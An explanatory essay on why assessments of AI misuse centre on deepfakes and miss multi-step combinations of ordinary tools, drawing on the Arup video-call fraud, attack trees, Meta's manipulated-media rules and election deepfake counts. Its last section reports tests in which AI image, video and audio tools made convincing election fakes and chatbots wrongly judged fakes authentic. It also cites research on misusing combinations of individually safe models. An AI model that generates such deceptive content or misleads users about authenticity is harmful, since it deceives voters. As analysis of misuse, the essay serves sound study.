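# Why assessments of AI misuse focus on one famous technique and miss combinations of ordinary tools

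## What a threat model covers, with a video-call fraud as the example

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what means, and what would stop them. Engineers have long written threat models for computer networks. AI developers, governments and researchers now write them for the misuse of AI in fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks and biology. Critics say that these assessments tend to start from one famous technique, such as deepfake video (video of a person made or altered with machine learning). They say most real harm takes several tools, services and people, most of them ordinary. A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 illustrates their point and also shows where their case is weaker than it looks.

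### The fraud against Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) put the loss at $25.6 million. Police announced the case in February without naming the company. Arup came forward in May, and its spokesperson confirmed to CNN that "fake voices and images were used", as Magramo reported in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*.

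The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply by the Secretary for Security to a legislator's question in June 2024. By that account and the press reports, the fraud needed at least these things besides the deepfake:

- a first approach, by a phishing email (a message in the name of someone the recipient trusts) about confidential transactions
- public video and audio of the people whom the fraudsters impersonated
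- a conferencing service
- a messaging app, for further payment instructions after the call
- company payment rules that let the money out, in 15 transfers over a week according to the South China Morning Post
- five local bank accounts to receive it

None of these requires AI. The deepfake itself had to look right for the length of one call, and it did less than early coverage suggested. In February a senior police officer said that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), which made it easy to picture a live meeting with synthetic colleagues. But the June reply described a recording, with no actual interaction between the employee and the fraudster.

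The call may still have been decisive. According to Fortune, the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, and he discovered the deception only when he checked with head office. If the call settled his doubts, an email alone would not have fooled this employee.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, preferred to call the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), he said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of the firm's systems, and that people have deceived one another for gain since history began. He also tried to make a deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes, and the result was not very convincing.

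The Arup fraud was a *composite pipeline*, a sequence of steps towards a harm in which different tools, services and people each do a part. Its *headline technique*, meaning the one famous model class or method around which people organise an assessment, a rule or a test, was deepfake video. Police said they had drawn attention to the case because it was the first of its kind in Hong Kong and the sum was large, the South China Morning Post reported.

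### What the deepfake added

The *bottleneck* of a pipeline is the step that most limits whether or how often the whole sequence succeeds. It does not have to be the headline technique. In a payment fraud, it could be finding an employee who can move money, persuading that employee, or getting the money out of the receiving account before anyone freezes it.

A case from October 2026 illustrates the last of these. A petrochemical company in Singapore sent 12.8 million US dollars, half of what Arup lost, to an account in Cambodia. Preliminary findings in Xinhua's *12.8 mln USD recovered in business email compromise scam targeting Singapore firm* (2026) attribute the deception to a spoofed email and do not mention a deepfake. The deception worked, but the banking stage failed because Cambodian police and the country's central bank froze the money and returned it.

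Frauds of this type, in which someone poses by email as a boss or business partner, are common. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) counts at least 414 of them between 1 January and the start of December 2026, with losses of at least S$63.9 million, or about S$154,000 a case. Some of these cases may have involved synthetic voices or video, but email fraud clearly causes large losses without them. Measuring what deepfakes add means subtracting this baseline. The remainder is the *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

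Even the video call has a precedent without AI. From late 2015 a gang impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, first by telephone and then on Skype, where one of them wore a silicone mask and sat in a copy of the minister's office. They asked rich and well-connected people for help with secret ransoms and took an estimated €80 million, according to the BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions*. DW's *France* (2020) reported that one businessman alone wired €42 million and that a Paris court sentenced the two leaders to 11 and 7 years in prison. The gang took more money than the Arup fraudsters did, so AI can at most have given the Arup fraudsters a cheaper or better way to do what had already been done with a mask.

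Cheaper and better impersonation can still matter a great deal. The mask gang needed a custom-made prop, a stage set and an actor, and many of the people they approached saw through the act. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged $129 million fraud on companies around the world. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) says the alleged scheme used fake voices and video of executives and lawyers. The last step was ordinary, as prosecutors say the accused laundered the proceeds through cryptocurrency (IBTimes UK, *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M*, 2026). If the allegations hold, the fakes had a real marginal effect, because the same trick could be repeated against many firms without a new mask for every executive.

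Comparing total losses cannot show how large that effect is. The Arup loss was well over a hundred times the average Singapore case, but Arup became famous partly because the loss was so large, and the Singapore petrochemical case shows that email fraud can also yield millions. Measuring the effect would require the number of attempts with and without a deepfake and how many of each succeeded, figures that fraudsters do not disclose.

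### Testing the system and testing the harm

Researchers who cannot observe criminals test AI systems instead. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do, and developers and governments often use the results to decide on its release or safeguards. Many evaluations are meant to measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person or group does at a task with an AI system than without it. Greig's 45-minute attempt was a small, informal capability evaluation. It showed that a curious executive can make a poor deepfake quickly, but it is weak evidence of whether a finance clerk would pay because of one.

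A tool's uplift on one task can differ greatly from the marginal risk it adds. It may make faking a face much easier but add little risk of fraud if an email would have persuaded the same victims. A modest improvement at the step where most attempts fail, however, could considerably increase the number of successful frauds.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made this point in criticizing an OpenAI study of biological threats. The study compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this better than earlier work with no such baseline, but the study measured access to information, and an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment. In their view, the real question was whether AI helps with those.

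Test results also depend on whether the model has *scaffolding*, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. A test of the bare model may understate what the same model can do with good scaffolding. The Arup fraud apparently needed none, because people carried the work from one step to the next. When software does that work, a combination of tools begins to look like a single system and is harder to distinguish from a single technique.

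### Attack trees and the kill chain

Computer security has had ways of writing down multi-step attacks for decades. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Some nodes are alternatives (OR): a burglar can pick the lock of a safe, or cut it open, or learn the combination. Others are joint requirements (AND): to overhear the combination, the burglar must listen in and must also get the owner to say it. If each branch carries a cost, the cost of the goal follows from two rules:

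- cost of an OR node = the smallest of its branches' costs
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its branches' costs

Schneier's example shows why this is useful. The cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the burglar can use threats instead for that amount. Defending one branch can therefore add no more to the cost of an attack than the difference between that branch and the next cheapest one.

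One can draw the Arup fraud in the same way. The top node is an AND node, because the attacker must reach an employee who can pay, persuade that employee and receive the money. The "persuade" step is an OR node, because the attacker could use an email, a telephone call, a man in a mask or a deepfake. Without deepfakes, the attacker would use the next best of these. How much worse that is for the attacker depends on the employee. Schneier likewise insisted that a tree means little unless the analyst knows who is attacking and what skill, money and appetite for risk they have.

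The *kill chain* comes from military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it at the arms company Lockheed Martin to describe intrusions by well-funded spies. It has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance (choosing and studying a target)
2. weaponization (preparing the malicious file)
3. delivery
4. exploitation (getting the code to run)
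5. installation (securing a lasting foothold)
6. command and control (a channel back to the intruder)
7. actions on objectives, usually the theft of data

The intruder has to get through all seven steps, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts from a single campaign. In the first, the intruders had a zero-day exploit, which is a way of using a software flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. The defenders blocked its delivery, so it didn't help the intruders. Hutchins and colleagues call the security industry's preoccupation with zero-days "myopic", because the exploit is only one change in a broader process. Critics now make nearly the same complaint about assessments of AI misuse.

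The two models differ slightly on what blocking one step achieves. In the kill chain, it stops the attack. In an attack tree, it does so only if the attacker has no other way to do that step. Hutchins and colleagues in effect concede this, since their intruders came back three months later with a new means of delivery. The kill chain also fits some harms badly. The tree is a better guide to frauds like the one at Arup, where nobody broke into the company's systems and so there was no foothold or channel for a defender to block.

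### Two claims and two errors

The criticism of AI misuse assessments consists of two separate claims.

The *focus claim* is that assessments of AI misuse centre on one technique. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this claim. They say the assumption that safety belongs to the model is "pervasive" among AI researchers and companies. They give examples, such as companies' spending on adversarial tests of their own models, but don't count how many researchers or companies hold the assumption. Assessments that already cover the whole sequence of steps, including the ordinary ones, would be evidence against the focus claim.

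After the Arup case, a Hong Kong legislator asked about frauds "involving deepfake", citing a reported tenfold rise in a year. The police had begun counting such frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, a reply of December 2024, brings the total to four. The cases are few, but one of them, a dating and cryptocurrency fraud, involved more than HK$360 million. By comparison, Hong Kong recorded 20,760 deceptions of all kinds in the first half of 2025, according to police figures in the Government's *LCQ9*, a reply of October 2025. The police can count only the deepfakes that someone recognises, so the true number is presumably higher. Along with tips for spotting a fake face, the police told people to confirm payment requests by telephone, which works just as well against a forged email or a silicone mask.

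A narrow focus is also not always a mistake. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. If that is right, it could be true both that assessments focus on one famous technique and that this focus is sometimes justified.

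The *combination claim*, that harm comes mostly from combinations, risks being trivial because almost every crime has several steps. It has content only if considering the other parts would change an assessor's view of how likely the harm is or where to stop it. Cases in which a single system carries out nearly the whole sequence would count against the claim, as would cases in which removing the headline technique would have prevented the harm because there was no ready substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it afterwards.

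An assessor who looks at only one technique can make two errors. The more familiar one is to overrate a technique that is not the bottleneck. Schneier's example was the email encryption program PGP, whose users worried about the length of their keys when attackers could far more easily record what they typed. Defenders who make this error spend effort on a step that attackers can avoid.

The opposite error to overrating a technique is missing a combination of tools that removes a bottleneck. This leaves the assessor too relaxed, rather than worried about the wrong thing. It happens when each tool passes its own test and nobody tests them together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) reports experiments in which people could misuse models jointly even when each was safe by itself, and concludes that testing models one at a time is inadequate.

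The Arup fraud could illustrate either error. If the employee would have paid on the strength of the email and the messages alone, then the attention to deepfakes was misplaced. If he would not have, then a phishing email he distrusted and a recording that could not answer him, each weak by itself, together overcame the one doubt that was stopping him from paying. The public evidence slightly favours the second reading, because he was reportedly suspicious at first, but it does not settle the matter.

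## A platform rule written for AI video: Meta and the looped Biden clip

People who write rules can focus on one famous technique, just as people who write assessments do, and a rule's wording shows exactly what they left out. Facebook's manipulated media policy is a good example because an outside body reviewed it in detail and published its reasons.

### The rule of January 2020

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced the policy on 6 January 2020. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the wording. Facebook would remove a video if it met both of these criteria:

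1. Someone had edited or synthesised it in ways an average person would not notice, and it would probably make viewers think that the person shown "said words that they did not actually say".
2. It was the product of AI or machine learning that merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the video appeared authentic.

The rule exempted parody, satire, and video "edited solely to omit or change the order of words", although cutting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Facebook's other rules, such as those on nudity and voter suppression, still applied to all media. Outside fact-checkers could also rate any video false, and Facebook would then show it to fewer people.

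The limits followed from the fear, described in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game* (Newcomb, 2020), that deepfakes might make someone appear to say something that started a war or swung an election. Facebook also wanted to show regulators that it was acting before that year's presidential election. Two days after the announcement, its head of policy told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the rule was "designed to prohibit the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people" (*Testimony of Monika Bickert*, Bickert, 2020). She conceded in the same statement that deepfakes were still relatively rare. Meta later gave the reviewers a more practical reason for limiting the rule to speech. In 2020, it had considered videos of people speaking the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably.

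In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, circulated on Facebook, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. BNN Bloomberg (2020) noted that it was not technically a deepfake, and Facebook admitted that it had moved too slowly to limit the video's reach. The new rule would not have applied to the video, because the edit needed no AI and Pelosi had said the words. Critics immediately objected that the policy was too narrow and that simple tools produced most of the manipulated media on the platform, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020).

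### Cheap fakes

Paris and Donovan (2019) had made the same point before the rule existed. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, they coined the term *cheap fake* for deceptive audio or video that people make with accessible software or none at all, for example by slowing or speeding up a recording, using a lookalike, or passing off footage of one event as another. They trace decades of manipulated recordings and conclude that deception has never needed advanced technology to succeed.

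Paris and Donovan place the methods on a spectrum, with deepfakes at one end because they take the most computing and the fewest people can make them. In Schneier's attack trees, an attacker can reach the goal of an OR node through any one of its branches. Facebook had banned a difficult branch and left the easier ones to its fact-checkers, so the ban did little to hinder a deceiver who could slow down a video.

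The spectrum's ranking of methods by how hard they are to use seems out of date, since Arup's chief information officer made a deepfake in 45 minutes. AI may now be the easiest way to produce some fakes, such as footage of an event that never took place. The spectrum also does not measure how many people each method fools.

### The looped clip

In October 2022 President Joe Biden voted in the midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed one above her chest, where she told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment when his hand touched her, so that he appeared to grope her. Posts with the altered clip went viral in January 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024).

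The post that became the test case appeared on Facebook that May. Its seven-second clip came with a sexual song lyric and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile". The post had about 30 views and no shares. A user reported it as hate speech, and Meta closed the report without a review. On appeal, a human reviewer left the post up.

Meta wrote in *Altered Video of President Biden* that reviews had concluded the clip's editing distorted what really happened. But the policy did not apply, because nobody had used AI and the clip did not show Biden saying anything he hadn't said.

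Fact-checking was meant to catch fakes like this one, and fact-checkers had already rated many posts containing the same clip. But they had rated the video and caption together, so Meta's matching software applied those ratings only to posts where both were nearly the same. This post had a different caption, and it had so few views that it never got priority for its own check.

Even if Meta had dropped the AI condition, its rule would not have covered the clip, because the rule applied only to videos that put false words in someone's mouth, and this one showed a false act. Without both conditions, the rule might still not have covered the clip, because it applied only to edits that an average person would miss. Most members of the Oversight Board thought the looping was obvious, but a minority thought it could still mislead an average user.

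### The Oversight Board's decision

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on posts but only has to respond to its recommendations. On 5 February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up but called the policy behind that decision incoherent.

The Board's main complaint was that the rule was based on how a video was made rather than on the harm Meta wanted to prevent. The policy said that manipulated media could "mislead", but under the human rights standards the Board applies, preventing people from being misled is not enough reason on its own to restrict speech. Meta needed to name a further harm, such as interference with the right to vote.

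The Board saw little sense in covering false words but not false acts. It also thought audio could deceive at least as well as video, because audio may offer fewer clues that something is wrong. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media*, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in an AI imitation of Biden's voice telling them there was no need to vote. The calls used AI to make Biden appear to say something he hadn't said, but the manipulated-media rule would not have covered an audio copy posted to Facebook.

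The outside experts and the people who sent comments agreed almost unanimously that the rule should not depend on whether content was made with AI or by another method. They broadly agreed that fakes made without AI were more common at the time and not necessarily less misleading. The Board added that nobody could reliably tell AI-made content from other content at Facebook's scale.

It made three recommendations:

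1. Extend the policy to audio, to acts as well as words, and to content made by any method.
2. Define in a single policy the harms it is meant to prevent, beyond people being misled.
3. Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and put a label on the media itself, in every identical copy.

The Board did not fully follow its own logic, since it also treated one medium differently for the sake of enforcement. It left photographs out for the time being because Meta might catch and label only a few of them, which would make the unlabelled ones look trustworthy.

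### What Meta changed

In April 2024 Meta accepted all three recommendations "in full" and agreed that its approach had been too narrow. It said it had written the rule when realistic AI content was rare and "the overarching concern was about videos". It planned to start labelling in May and to stop removing videos solely under the old policy in July.

The new system had an ordinary label, "Made with AI", which still depended on technique, and a more prominent one for content with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, whatever technique was used. Meta supported the change with a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% of whom favoured warning labels for AI-generated content that shows people saying things they did not say. The survey question covered only AI-generated content and only false speech, two limits that the Board had just criticised.

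The 2026 text of Meta's *Misinformation* standard still includes the prominent label. Meta "may" apply it to a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, that someone has "digitally created or altered" and that is especially likely to mislead people about something of public concern. The rule is no longer limited to AI or to spoken words, but the harm it addresses is still deception. Meta considers the second recommendation implemented, though that seems too generous an assessment.

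Meta now has three labels. It automatically puts "AI Info" on still images whose files carry a marker from the AI tool that made them, but puts it on video and audio only if the person posting discloses the use of AI. Meta's in-house policy teams decide when to apply "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's reach, though users who try to reshare a High Risk post see a warning.

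Two later cases tested the broader wording. After the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested in March 2025, a Facebook video supposedly showed a crowd rallying for him in the Netherlands. It was footage of a protest in Serbia with a caption, a song and chants of "Duterte!" added. The original post had about 100,000 views. The 2020 rule had not covered cheap fakes of this kind. The new rule did, but Meta applied no label. The Oversight Board found in *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* that the video should have carried the High Risk label. In February 2026 Meta promised more internal guidance but declined to change the public wording (*Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, 2025).

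The other case did involve AI. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a page posing as a news source shared a generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) ruled that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. Meta's policy teams looked at the post only after the Board took the case, when they thought it was too late for a label to matter.

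The 2020 rule would have missed this video too, because it contained no person speaking. Facebook had adopted that rule amid fears that a deepfake could start a war, but an AI fake about an actual war would have fallen outside it. The four videos fail its conditions in different ways:

| Video | Made with AI | Shows a person saying false words | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi, 2019 | No | No | Facebook admitted acting too slowly |
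| Biden, 2023 | No | No | Stayed up without a label |
| Duterte rally, 2025 | None reported | Yes, a chanting crowd | Stayed up without a label |
| Haifa, 2025 | Yes | No | No label; went when Meta disabled the accounts behind it |

These fakes are not a fair sample, because a list of those that stayed up leaves out any video that Facebook removed under the old rule. Neither the Board's 2024 decision nor Meta's reply gives the number of such removals.

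The Haifa video was also one part of a composite pipeline. A similar video had appeared on TikTok. The Facebook page had 161,000 followers and could earn money from viewers, and the people running it had broken Meta's rules on false identity and on artificially boosting engagement. Meta discovered this only when the Oversight Board asked about the accounts. The Board thought enforcing those rules could have prevented the harm, and that measures aimed at individual posts often fail. Rules about account behaviour apply whether a page posts AI video or old footage of Serbia.

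Even so, the Board now wants Meta to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, covering labels, disclosure and records of where a file came from. Two years earlier, it had told Meta to disregard how content was made. The two positions are compatible because the new standard would help users know what they are looking at even when nobody is trying to deceive them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta said it would make the changes when "technically and operationally possible".

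### The case for a rule about technique

A rule limited to one technique can still be a sensible choice. Meta argues that nobody can write a complete list of forbidden falsehoods, and that a general ban on misinformation would be unenforceable. Under a ban on AI-made video of false speech, users at least know what they may not post, and jokes and ordinary editing are still allowed. The Oversight Board saw some merit in judging how a message was made, since moderators who do that are less likely to favour one political side than those who judge whether the message is true.

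A rule based on how a video was made is clear to the person who posts it, who usually knows the method, but less clear to the moderator, who has to infer it from the file. Meta also published the policy in two places with different wording, and one version contained an apparent error that made it nearly meaningless.

The enforcement argument was probably stronger in 2020, if videos of speech really were the easiest to detect. It is weak now because Meta cannot automatically label AI video, and the person behind the Haifa page was never going to disclose the use of AI. But the broader rule has not been enforced well either, because removing the AI condition did not give Meta the means to apply it. Someone at Meta still has to judge both the risk of deception and the importance of the subject, and nobody did so in time in the Duterte and Haifa cases.

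The need to protect satire and ordinary editing is the best of the three arguments, at least when the penalty is removal. Removing "misleading edits" would threaten a great deal of political mockery, and most of the Board thought even this ugly clip should stay up. The narrow rule therefore gave the majority the result it wanted, though for reasons it rejected. If the penalty is a label instead, a mistake harms the speaker much less and a broad rule is easier to defend.

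Today's rule might well leave the looped clip unlabelled too, since the edit is obvious and the post had hardly any viewers. The fallback of fact-checking has also shrunk. The Oversight Board records that in January 2025 Meta announced it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. The Board has asked Meta to report how many High Risk labels it attaches in each quarter of 2026, which would show how often the company uses the broader rule.

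## AI in election campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Figures on Meta's labels would show how one company handles deceptive media, but not how much of it is made with AI. Several groups have tried to count AI fakes in elections, and their figures for 2024 were far below what forecasters had feared. The figures for 2026 are much higher, but they measure something different.

### Forecasts and counts for 2024

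Countries with more than half of the world's people held major elections in 2024. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying it. Most US adults feared that AI tools would spread more falsehoods during the campaign, according to a poll cited in PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Three researchers, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, had argued in 2023 that the fear was overblown, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. In their view, demand for false stories limits their spread more than supply does, and a realistic fake can still have little effect if it does not fit what its audience already believes.

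Kapoor and Narayanan were also sceptics. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections. They asked whether anyone had meant to deceive in each case and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" found no deceptive intent in 39 of the cases. Candidates and supporters often wanted better campaign material, and one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception. In every case, a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. One video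 in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan made the cost estimate themselves, and it covers only a single item. A few hundred dollars is little to a government or a party, but it adds up for anyone who wants a thousand versions in a dozen languages. The database could also be missing many cases, because it includes only those that someone noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, and point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which starts earlier, has only 133 entries. But if both lists depend on press reports, they would miss the same cases.

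The International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent scientific organisation, counted 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. India and the United States had 30 each, and a fifth of the countries had none. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, wrongly describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation, although the same summary classes 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates as beneficial. The panel probably undercounted in countries with little press coverage, low internet use or restrictions on speech. It could not trace the original source in 46% of cases.

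Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. This figure is at least a share of a defined total, but it leaves out everything the fact-checkers never looked at. The looped Biden clip showed how a post with few views could stay at the back of their queue. The figure also leaves out fakes that they did not recognise as AI. Other large platforms published nothing comparable.

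Although none of the three counts measured how many people saw a fake or believed it, deceptive AI content was rarer in all of them than the forecasts implied. Comparisons with cheap fakes suggest the same. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one, according to Kapoor and Narayanan.

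The ratio was lower in the Philippines a year later. Tsek.ph, a coalition of fact-checkers, identified 35 distinct altered claims between 11 February and 10 May 2025, during the campaign for the midterm elections. CoverStory's *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reports that 11 of them probably used deepfakes and the other 24 were simpler edits. One of these edits reused a celebrity's real endorsement of one Senate candidate to make it look as if he backed 12 others.

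Tsek.ph's 31% can't be compared directly with Meta's 1%, because it is a share of altered media, while Meta's figure is a share of all misinformation, most of which may involve no altered media. Tsek.ph also counted each claim once, however many copies circulated, and some of its 11 deepfakes promoted scams or dubious products. Thirty-five items are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that by 2025 deepfakes were no longer rare in at least one country's election.

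### What people missed while looking for deepfakes

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, provide some of the most direct evidence that assessments of AI misuse focus on one famous technique. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and some people in India who made political content. The defenders had mainly expected AI to produce deceptive attacks on candidates. Daepp and colleagues concluded that the word "deepfakes" had disproportionately influenced what defenders expected and which countermeasures they prioritized.

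The interviewees saw few such attacks compared with other uses. Indian consultants and influencers often made it obvious that they had used AI, or used it to flatter a candidate, because they worried about the law and their reputations. In Taiwan, defenders were more concerned about efforts to make an opinion look more common than it was. AI helped by translating a message and rewording it so that many copies seemed to come from different people. A database of deepfakes would record hardly any of this, because no single post has to contain anything false.

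The researchers found their interviewees through experts and through other interviewees, so the interviews cannot show how common each practice was. But they do change how one should read the low counts for 2024, which are decent evidence that forecasters overrated deepfakes but poor evidence that AI had little effect on political communication as a whole.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 became the standard example of an election deepfake. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged for it to reach thousands of voters two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary. The voice was one part of a sequence, and regulators treated the parts quite differently:

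1. **The recording.** A magician made it with a voice-cloning tool and said that Kramer had paid him $150. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, did not fine him.
2. **The caller number.** The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller numbers.
3. **The dialling.** Life Corporation, a company in Texas, placed the calls. New Hampshire's attorney general ordered it to stop.
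4. **The telephone network.** Lingo Telecom carried the calls and vouched to other carriers for the number they displayed. It paid $1 million to settle with the FCC, which said it had not checked properly.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Both financial penalties therefore concerned the caller number, and the FCC could have imposed them even if Kramer had hired an impressionist instead of using AI. The FCC also responded to the use of AI, ruling in February 2024 that cloned voices fall under its existing restrictions on calls with artificial or recorded voices.

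Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, since it was a fixed message and not a live conversation. They also doubt that it had much effect, because voters had to believe that the president was personally calling to ask them not to vote. Nobody has shown how many stayed home because of it. The clone presumably saved Kramer some time and money, but he still needed a company to place the calls and a carrier to accept them. The carrier was the best place to stop him, because checking whether the customer had any right to use the number would have blocked the calls whatever was on the recording.

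### Political advertising in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of American academics who track political advertising, found about $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 election cycle. Its running totals for the 2026 midterms come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and, for October, from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026):

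| Date of the count | AI-made ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a spending total from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

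The project includes an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if the press or the tracking firm AdImpact reports AI content in it, or if the project's coders suspect AI and the team agrees. The true figure is almost certainly higher because no federal rule requires a label. In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer. By late October the share was over 70%, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The project's co-director Michael Franz said in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches the obvious deepfakes and misses subtler uses. The 2024 figure could be too low for the same reason, which would exaggerate the growth, but overlooked ads could not plausibly explain a rise from thousands of dollars to well over a hundred million.

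The sum includes ads that AI merely "enhanced" and many others that are closer to caricature, so it does not measure deception. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton beneath the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Daepp and colleagues would presumably class it as derogatory but fairly obvious. Others were harder to recognise. PolitiFact described ads in the Texas Senate race in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, appeared to say that Jesus was "a radical feminist" at an event that never happened. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads about him within several days.

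The $137 million is an estimate of what campaigns paid to run the ads on television and online, not what they spent on AI. It works out at more than $600,000 an ad, so the few hundred dollars that Kapoor and Narayanan estimated for making a fake by hand hardly matters. Hiring actors would have cost more than using AI, but no well-funded campaign would have cancelled a $600,000 broadcast over the difference. AI more likely affected how quickly campaigns could produce ads, how many they could try, and what they were willing to show an opponent doing.

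### Tests of what chatbots will make

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. In the text tests, the researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and votes by noncitizens. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made small factual errors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported a similar result in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), where no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

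Every image, video and audio tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false content, such as a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, or a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots answered incorrectly, including about images they had generated themselves. A further test, after a California law began to require detection tools, showed no improvement.

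The safeguards also changed within months. In October, Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT became stricter and answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons.

The image tests are much less reassuring about some of the same products than the text tests, which alone would have led an assessor to conclude that chatbots were a defence against election falsehoods. Both sets of tests measure capability at a single step, and neither shows that anyone would see or believe the fake memo, which a competent forger could have typed up years ago. The failure to recognise fakes may matter more, because a voter who is unsure about a picture can now ask a chatbot and, on this evidence, will often get the wrong answer.

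Election officials, who might have corrected such errors, have also lost support, for reasons unrelated to AI models. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the federal government had withdrawn much of the training and information-sharing it used to offer them.

### Front organisations and invented journalists

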